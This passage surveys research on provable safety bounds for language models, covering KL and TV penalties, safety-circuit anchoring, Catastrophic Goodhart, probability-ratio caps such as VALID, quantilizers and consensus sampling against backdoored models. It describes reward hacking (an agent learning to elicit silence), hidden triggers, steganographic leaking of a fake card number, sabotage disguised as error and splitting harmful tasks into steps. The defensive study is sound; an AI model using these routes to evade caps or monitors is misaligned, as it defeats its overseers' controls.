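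Alfarra and colleagues wanted phones to have the safety of a guarded system without running two models. They train a soft prompt, a list of 100 artificial word vectors placed before the user's text, so that the language model imitates the guarded system. Here P is the guarded system and Q is the imitation. Besides their TV bound, they prove that at a given prompt, the average of any score between −1 and 1 differs between P and Q by at most √(2·KL(P‖Q)). Training reduces the average distance over 10,000 prompts from one dataset or 5,000 from another. The KL in this order rises by only 0.001 if the imitation adds a new kind of harm once in 1,000 replies.

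The guarantee requires a small TV distance, but the TV training loss can't show that the distance is small. The loss comes from an upper bound that divides Q's probability of a whole reply by the guard's probability of accepting that reply. Suppose the guard accepts everything and Q imitates the system perfectly, so the true TV is 0. A long reply might have a probability of 10^-50 under Q and a 100% chance of acceptance, so the upper bound is still almost 1. Minimizing this loss can still make Q a good imitation, and both the TV and KL versions worked well in the paper's experiments. Using the theorem as a certificate would require estimating the TV separately, for example by sampling trajectories.

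The third method compares activations inside the model instead of its outputs. Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, study self-evolution, in which a model trains on problems it generates itself. Over 500 steps, three models went from refusing 96–99% of harmful requests to refusing roughly 70–75%. To prevent this, Liu, Fu and Ho identify a "safety circuit", a set of less than 2% of the model's internal features that strongly influences refusals. They then penalize the KL divergence between the circuit's activations before and after training.

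If this divergence is at most ε, then by their theorem the average probability of refusing harmful prompts changes by at most C√ε. They give no value for C, which depends on the size of the circuit, the largest activation and how sharply the refusal probability changes with the activations. The proof also treats the refusal probability as a fixed function of the circuit's activations. This assumption fails if training changes how later parts of the model respond to the same activations. Switching the circuit off in one Llama model lowered the refusal rate from 96.2% to 48.7%, so the circuit matters but does not account for every refusal.

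The measured results are better than the guarantee. On 520 harmful requests that Liu and colleagues had not used to find the circuit, refusal rates stayed above 95%. After 5,000 steps, an anchored Gemma model still refused 95.8%, compared with 61.2% without the anchor. But refusal rates don't measure harms that begin with an innocent request, and the theorem doesn't bound those harms either.

### Staying close to an imitation

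Cohen and colleagues argue that a KL penalty can fail even when the divergence from P is small. They assume that the reward is an imperfect measure of what people want, so a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward is likely to be bad. They also assume that P is only an imitation of the people we trust, learned from examples of their behavior.

The second premise already causes a problem, because two distributions can each have a small KL divergence from a third while one has a large divergence from the other. Suppose people never take some action, while their imitator P takes it 1% of the time and otherwise matches them. The divergence of the people from P is only 0.01 nats. If Q copies P exactly, its divergence from P is zero, but its divergence from the people is infinite.

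The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every program that could explain its training data and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program that predicts human behavior, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until some new kind of event happens and then pursues the reward. If the switch takes k extra bits of code, the longer program starts with at least 2^-k times the weight of the original. The training data can't reduce this ratio, because the event has never happened and so the two programs have made identical predictions.

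The imitator therefore gives the switch a probability of roughly 2^-k or more. An agent that waits for the event and then pursues the reward has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about k bits, or 0.69k nats, however long it continues. For a switch of 100 bits, that is 69 nats over the agent's whole lifetime. More training data increases the KL required for the switch only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this increase is extremely slow.

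They then tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher, an unmodified copy of Mixtral played the student, and the reward measured how positive the student's replies sounded. Agents with a KL budget of 20 nats learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing too, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After those, the unmodified Mixtral was likely to stay silent too, so further silence added little KL divergence. Silence was at least as common in longer conversations with the same total budget.

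Agents allowed 10 nats of divergence from Mixtral did the same thing less consistently. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the original model's conversations to theirs 85% of the time. At a divergence of 10 nats, a set of conversations with a probability of 1 in 22,000 under P can be certain under Q. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human teachers in the training data would keep answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent diverged from the human data by more than 10 nats, even though it stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral.

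The theory relies on an imitator that nobody can build, and the experiment produced a teacher that was rude but not dangerous. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment didn't test whether strategies with nearly maximal reward are simple. They based their results on six agents and discarded a seventh that had learned poorly.

A company that has tested P itself doesn't have to assume that P only imitates something trustworthy. But the tests would also have to cover odd behaviors that P shows once in 22,000 conversations, since fine-tuning can make those routine.

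The proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of the data assigns it. With the remaining probability, it asks a person for help. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, the fine-tuned model's KL divergence from this imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the people being imitated. Nobody yet knows how to compute the imitator efficiently, and it might ask for help too often to be useful.

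Cohen and colleagues also show that limiting TV during training would be worse. Among all policies within a given TV of P, the one with the highest expected reward increases the probability only of reward-maximizing actions. A TV bound still limits how much the behavior can change, but an optimizer will make the full change allowed, all of it toward the behavior we fear, even if P is perfectly trustworthy.

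### Rare outputs with enormous rewards

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the measured reward as the true value of an output plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential, a policy can get an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. The argument doesn't require imitation or a clever agent.

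For example, suppose a reward above t has probability 1/t³ under P, which is a heavy tail. Q can raise its average reward by about 10 by producing rewards above 1,000 in 1% of its outputs, or above a million in one output in 100,000. The table compares the KL penalty for doing this with the penalty under a light tail, where a reward above t has probability e^(−t).

| Rewards above | Their probability under Q | KL with the heavy tail | KL with the light tail |
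|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^-2 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^-5 | 0.0003 | 10 |

With the heavy tail, the same average gain requires less KL divergence when it comes from higher rewards. With the light tail, it always requires about 10 nats. In the heavy-tailed case, Q behaves like P nearly all the time, so a small TV bound wouldn't exclude it either. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic because the measured reward can grow without limit while the true value stays no better than P's. The outputs themselves could also cause a catastrophe, but the term doesn't imply that they do.

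They also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then the optimal policy reaches an arbitrarily high true value as the penalty gets weaker. A developer can exclude heavy tails by using a bounded reward, such as whether a program passes its tests, but for some tasks this distorts the goal. For example, a trading agent with a capped reward would have no reason to avoid losses beyond the cap.

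Reward models in use at the time appeared to be light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a Llama model, then searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. Producing the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have raised the KL divergence by about 13 nats and the average reward by only about 0.02. The search could cover only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it may have missed some with higher rewards.

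Training may also not find a low-KL policy that exploits a heavy tail, because it is only one of many high-reward policies. Kwa and colleagues expect that with an ordinary penalty, the reward and the KL would probably both keep growing instead. They consider such a low-KL exploit more likely when developers adjust the penalty to keep the KL near a fixed target.

The assumption that the errors are independent of true quality is less plausible than the assumption that they are light-tailed. In earlier experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, pushing the measured reward too high reduced the true quality of the outputs. If the errors in those experiments were also light-tailed, they must have depended on true quality. Kwa and colleagues therefore conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why reinforcement learning from human feedback has worked as well as it has.

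### The case for the penalty

A KL penalty keeps a model's common behavior near the reference. If the KL at a prompt is 0.02 nats, Pinsker's inequality guarantees that no behavior becomes more or less frequent there by more than ten percentage points. Even when the KL is larger, the penalty discourages changes that the reward doesn't require. The experiments in which too much optimization reduced quality also support keeping the KL low, because the damage appeared as the KL grew.

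A KL penalty can improve safety and usefulness together. Lee and colleagues tried a version of their method that penalizes KL(P‖Q) on benign prompts, using a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters. The average of the harmful reply and needless refusal rates fell from 29.7% to 26.4%, and accuracy on reasoning tests rose from 44.0% to 45.5%. The penalty added little computing time. These results come from one small model.

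The penalty's weakness is that it barely discourages large relative increases in rare behaviors. If P uses a friendly tone in half of its replies and Q does so in 90%, the change adds 0.37 nats of KL divergence. Raising the rate of a catastrophe from one in 10^9 to one in 1,000 adds 0.013 nats, almost 30 times less. KL averages the log ratio over Q's outputs, so a millionfold increase adds little as long as the output remains rare. Ruling out such an increase requires a limit on the largest ratio of Q's probability to P's.

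## Capping probability ratios in the sampler

A program that can compute two models' output probabilities can cap their ratio directly. A capable but untrusted draft model D proposes an output, the trusted model P scores it, and the program blocks or changes outputs that are much more likely under D than under P. If it does this correctly, the combined system Q satisfies Q(A) ≤ c·P(A) for every event A, where c is the cap. Speculative decoding also compares D with P, but it reproduces P's output distribution exactly, while a cap above 1 lets D influence the distribution.

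### What a cap of 1,000 allows

With c = 1,000, a catastrophe that P causes once in 10^9 tasks is one that Q causes at most once in 10^6 tasks. The two models can still behave very differently. If Q writes only outputs from a set that has probability 0.001 under P, in the same proportions as P, the ratio is exactly 1,000 on those outputs and the TV is 0.999.

A cap of 1,000 also keeps the KL divergence of Q from P at or below 6.9 nats, although a KL limit of 6.9 nats doesn't imply any cap.

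The cap limits increases in probability but not decreases. Suppose P reports a break-in 99% of the time. P fails to report 1% of the time, and a cap of 1,000 allows Q to raise that to 100%, so Q might never report one. For the cap to guarantee that Q reports at least 99% of break-ins, P would have to fail to report at most one in 100,000.

The guarantee also depends on P's own probability of causing harm. If P causes some harm once in 1,000 tasks, the cap allows Q to cause it every time. Showing by plain sampling that P's rate is below 10^-9 takes about 3 billion trajectories. Without that many samples, a low rate needs other evidence, such as knowing that P's training data contained nothing like that harm.

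### A guide model that never sees the prompt

*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) uses a cap to keep a chatbot on its intended topic. The paper's sampler, VALID, combines a large general model D with a small guide model P, trained from scratch on text about that topic. P scores each reply without taking the user's prompt as input. Given a prompt x, VALID works as follows.

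1. D writes a reply y with n tokens.
2. The program computes D(y|x), the reply's probability under D given the prompt, and P(y), its probability under the guide.
3. It returns the reply if log₂(D(y|x)/P(y)) is at most kn, where k is an adjustable allowance per token.
4. Otherwise it tries again, and after R failed attempts it declines to answer.

The allowance grows with the length of the reply because the ratio does too. In an example by Emde and colleagues, D gives every token a probability of 0.1, while the guide gives each on-topic token 0.05 and each off-topic token 0.01. The table applies these probabilities to ten-token replies, with a single attempt and k = 2, which allows a ratio of up to 4^10, or about a million.

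| Reply | Probability under D | Probability under P | Ratio | Result | Bound at every prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On topic | 10^-10 | 10^-13 | 10^3 | Accepted | 10^-7 |
| Off topic | 10^-10 | 10^-20 | 10^10 | Rejected | 10^-14 |

The last column comes from a short proof. In any one attempt, D proposes y with probability D(y|x). The program returns y only if it passes the test, in which case D(y|x) is at most 2^(kn)·P(y). Each attempt therefore returns y with at most that probability, and adding up the R attempts gives

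$$Q(y \mid x) \le R\cdot 2^{kn}\cdot P(y)$$

The prompt x doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the bound holds for every prompt, including jailbreaks that nobody has discovered yet, and no one has to search for them. It also holds if D has a hidden trigger, because an attacker can change what D writes but not P(y).

An attack that makes D more likely to write a forbidden reply also increases the ratio, which can lead the program to reject the reply. In an example from Emde and colleagues, the prompt tells D to repeat the sentence "The cow drinks milk". D is then very likely to write it, and the program may reject it for that reason. If the prompt only asks which animal drinks milk, the program may accept the same reply, but D is less likely to write it. The attacker's best option is a prompt for which D's probability of writing the reply is just under the limit.

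### Refusals and accuracy

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. For the medical system, D was Llama-3-8B, and the guide was a 184-million-parameter model trained on about 200,000 question-answer pairs. The off-topic examples came from a general question-answering dataset with its medical categories removed.

With k set so that VALID wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic texts, 95% of the off-topic texts in all three systems had a bound below 10^-10. For the median off-topic text in the medical system, the bound was about 10^24 times lower than the probability that D gave the text after its ordinary prompt. With k = 5.35, the medical system rejected 99% of off-topic texts and only 1% of on-topic ones, and the median bound was still 10^19 times lower.

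A stricter goal is to keep the bound below a limit ε for every off-topic text in the test set. With ε = 10^-5 and one attempt per prompt, the medical system wrongly rejected 15% of on-topic texts. Emde and colleagues also measured the effect on PubMedQA, a benchmark of medical questions. They counted an answer only if D chose correctly and VALID accepted the correct answer written out in full.

| Limit ε | Score on PubMedQA |
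|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 10^-5 | 66.7% |
| 10^-10 | 47.7% |

The strictest setting loses about a third of the correct answers. Allowing more attempts recovers some rejected answers and raises the bound only in proportion to the number of attempts. Using the guide alone would require no cap, but the guide answers questions much worse than D does.

Ignoring the prompt can also let wrong answers through. "Once a year" is a reasonable answer to a question about filing taxes, so a tax chatbot might also accept it as an answer to how often someone should shower. Emde and colleagues add that a small guide may not distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. A medical guide might therefore accept a dangerous dose as readily as a correct one.

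### Many replies, each with a small probability

VALID's theorem bounds the probability of each individual reply, but a harmful event usually includes many replies. If instructions for tax fraud contain 30 words that each have one synonym, there are over a billion versions. Even if each version has a probability of at most 10^-9, the total probability of all versions can reach 1.

For a service that handles ten requests per second and can tolerate one off-topic reply per year, Emde and colleagues recommend an ε of about 10^-9. The service handles about 3 × 10^8 requests per year, so this ε meets the target if there is only one forbidden reply. With 10,000 forbidden replies, each with probability ε, there could be about 3,000 off-topic replies per year.

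Adding up the bounds for an event A that consists of n-token replies gives

$$Q(A \mid x) \le R\cdot 2^{kn}\cdot P(A)$$

With k = 5.35, the allowance is a factor of 41 per token, or about 10^80 for a 50-token reply. The bound would be informative only if the guide assigned the forbidden replies a total probability below 10^-80. Emde and colleagues don't compute this total, because the forbidden set is too large to list and hard to define precisely. Their certificate therefore shows that no prompt can make the system reliably recite a particular off-topic text, but not that the system stays on topic under attack. The rejection rates are evidence that it usually stays on topic for ordinary prompts.

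### A cap at every token

A sampler can also cap probability ratios during generation. At each position, it starts with D's next-token distribution and lowers any probability above c times P's to that limit. It then moves the excess to tokens still below their limits. Here is one step with c = 2, for an agent whose actions are each a single token.

| Next action | P | D | Limit | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
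| List the files | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.392 |
| Move a file | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.588 |
| Delete a file | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Even if D always wanted to delete a file, Q would do so only 2% of the time at this step.

If each token's probability ratio is capped at c, any event over n tokens can become up to c^n times as likely, because the ratios multiply along the trajectory, as with lenience in speculative decoding.

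| Cap per token | Tokens | Cap on the whole trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10^30 |
| 1.001 | 10,000 | 22,000 |
| 1.00069 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

A cap of 2 therefore guarantees almost nothing after 100 tokens. A cap of 1.00069 gives a useful guarantee for a long trajectory, but it leaves D almost no influence. A token's probability could rise from 0.5 under P to only about 0.50035.

Varying the cap is better. The sampler can track the product of the caps it has used and switch to P alone once that product reaches a fixed total. With a total of 1,024, it could use a cap of 2 at ten positions and copy P everywhere else. If P is evenly divided between two options at each of those positions, D can determine ten binary choices. That could be enough to select a good approach to a problem, provided P already gives that approach a reasonable probability.

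The inequality also gives a lower bound on how often P itself fails. Suppose D is a version of P trained to fail, and the total cap is 1,000. If the capped sampler fails in 5% of runs, P must fail in at least 0.005% of runs, or one in 20,000. This bound remains valid if D produces only some of the possible kinds of failure, but it may then be far below P's true rate.

### A cap on the whole trajectory

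Instead of capping the ratio at each token, a program can let D finish a trajectory y and return it only if D(y)/P(y) is at most c. If the program makes only one attempt, every event other than a refusal is at most c times as likely as under P, regardless of the trajectory's length. D can give some tokens much higher probability than P does, as long as lower ratios on other tokens keep the ratio for the whole trajectory at most c.

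With this kind of cap, longer trajectories lead to more refusals. For example, the two inference engines' log-probabilities for a token differed with a standard deviation of 0.051. By the same bell-curve approximation as before, only about 12% of 10,000-token trajectories would pass a cap of 1,000, even though both engines run the same weights. Almost all 500-token trajectories would pass, apart from those that are impossible on one engine. The log-probabilities of two different models would usually differ much more.

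These refusals don't arise if P generates the candidates and another system only chooses among them. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed such an agent, called a quantilizer, in a 2016 workshop paper. *When to use quantilization* defines a q-quantilizer as an agent that returns a random action from the top fraction q of a base distribution, ranked by expected utility. The base distribution could be the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is.

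If P is the base distribution and q is 0.1, the top tenth of actions has a total probability of 0.1 under P. Choosing only from that tenth makes each of its actions ten times as likely and rules out the rest. In general,

$$Q(y) \le \frac{P(y)}{q} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\text{cost}] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[\text{cost}]$$

The second inequality holds for any nonnegative cost, even one the designer forgot to include in the utility function. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarizes Taylor's results, gives a factor of 10 for the top 10% of actions and 100 for the top 1%. Taylor also proves that no other strategy with the same limit on cost does better. *When to use quantilization* explains that people may forget to list a possible failure when they write a reward, but are less likely to leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

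For a language model, an action can be a whole trajectory. A simple variant draws N trajectories from P and lets D choose one. The chosen trajectory can be harmful only if at least one of the N is harmful, which has probability at most N·P(A). With N = 1,000, this caps the probability ratio at 1,000 for trajectories of any length, but it takes 1,000 times as much computation as a single answer from P. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* also criticizes quantilizers for requiring a lot of computation for the advantage they bring.

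The guarantee is much weaker if the agent makes a new choice at every step. Ten successive choices from the top tenth can make a particular sequence of actions 10^10 times as likely. According to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

### Using several models when some may be unsafe

All these methods require knowing which model to trust. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume only that at least s models in a group are safe, without knowing which ones. Their algorithm picks a model at random and draws an output from it. It then computes the output's probability under every model and accepts the output with probability

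$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ smallest probabilities}}{\text{average of all the probabilities}}$$

If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it abstains.

Suppose a reply has probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.60 under three models, and s = 2. The average of all three is 0.21, and the average of the two smallest is 0.015. In each round, the algorithm draws this reply with probability 0.21 and accepts it with probability 0.015/0.21, so it outputs the reply with probability 0.015. If the third model's probability were 1 instead of 0.60, the output probability would still be 0.015.

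The average of the s smallest probabilities is never more than the average over any s models, including the safe ones. Adding this up over all outputs in an event A and over R rounds gives

$$Q(A) \le R \times \text{average of } P_i(A) \text{ over the } s \text{ safest models}$$

This applies to every event at every fixed prompt. With three models and s = 2, an attacker would have to plant a backdoor in at least two of them for it to work. Kalai and colleagues expect less protection against jailbreaks, since the same jailbreak often works on many models.

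Here the TV distance affects how often the system can answer. The overlap between two safe models is 1 minus their TV. If three models include two safe ones with an overlap of at least 0.2, the algorithm abstains with probability at most 0.9^R after R rounds, which is 12% for 20 rounds. If the two safe models have a TV of 0.99, as estimated for 10,000 tokens on the two engines, guaranteeing an answer half the time takes about 140 rounds. The risk bound grows with every round. Kalai and colleagues warn that independently trained models may overlap very little on long texts.

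They tested the algorithm on images that can contain hidden messages. Two of the three sources were ordinary samples from the image model Janus-Pro-7B, and the third hid a fictitious 20-digit credit card number in each image. Choosing a source at random would return an image with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no such images on 30 prompts, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. With so few prompts, the true rate of images with a hidden number could still be as high as 12%. The test was also easy, because the two ordinary sources had the same distribution and the third gave probability 1 to its own image.

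The algorithm limits hidden messages because the unsafe models can only influence which of R safe samples it returns, or make it abstain. With R + 1 possible outcomes, each response leaks at most log₂(R + 1) bits. For four rounds this is 2.3 bits, far less than the 67 bits needed for the card number. But leaks can accumulate, and the bound does not rule out sending the whole number over 29 images.

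*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method by recording acceptance probabilities after failed draws and using them to identify models that are unsafe to sample from on a particular task.

### Capability and a weak trusted model

A cap limits good outcomes as well as bad ones. If P solves a research problem once in 10^12 attempts, a cap of 1,000 keeps Q's success rate at or below 10^-9, however capable D is. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* similarly objects that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful.

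This objection is strongest when success and harm are about equally rare under P. Suppose instead that P solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and sabotages its work once in 10^12. A thousand attempts then have a 63% chance of including at least one solution, while the chance of choosing a sabotaged attempt is at most 10^-9. So a cap works best when P sometimes succeeds but almost never causes harm. It also requires some way to recognize a correct solution.

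Kalai and colleagues accept that their method may discard an output that only one model could have produced, because "a lone 'genius' model could also be the malicious one". They suggest that large models could give short hints to a small trusted model, which then writes the answer. This would help with problems the small model can solve once given the right idea, but probably not with work it can't understand.

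A weak P can also be a poor baseline for harm, because some sabotage looks like incompetence. If P accidentally writes an exploitable security flaw in one program out of 10,000, a cap of 1,000 lets D insert the same kind of flaw on purpose in one out of ten. A more competent P would make this mistake less often, but it would also be more capable of deliberate sabotage, so it would be harder to establish that its rate of harm is low.

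Abstaining is not always safe either. The consensus sampling theorem rests on the assumption that it is harmless, which is reasonable for a chatbot. But an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's database may leave the data unusable.

Finally, a harmful task can be divided into harmless-looking steps. If each of five requests has its own cap of 10, the combined sequence can be up to 100,000 times as likely as under P. Limiting this would require one cap for the whole series, which would leave D less influence on each request. Even then, a cap would not prevent the series if P readily carries out every step, because the series is already likely under P.
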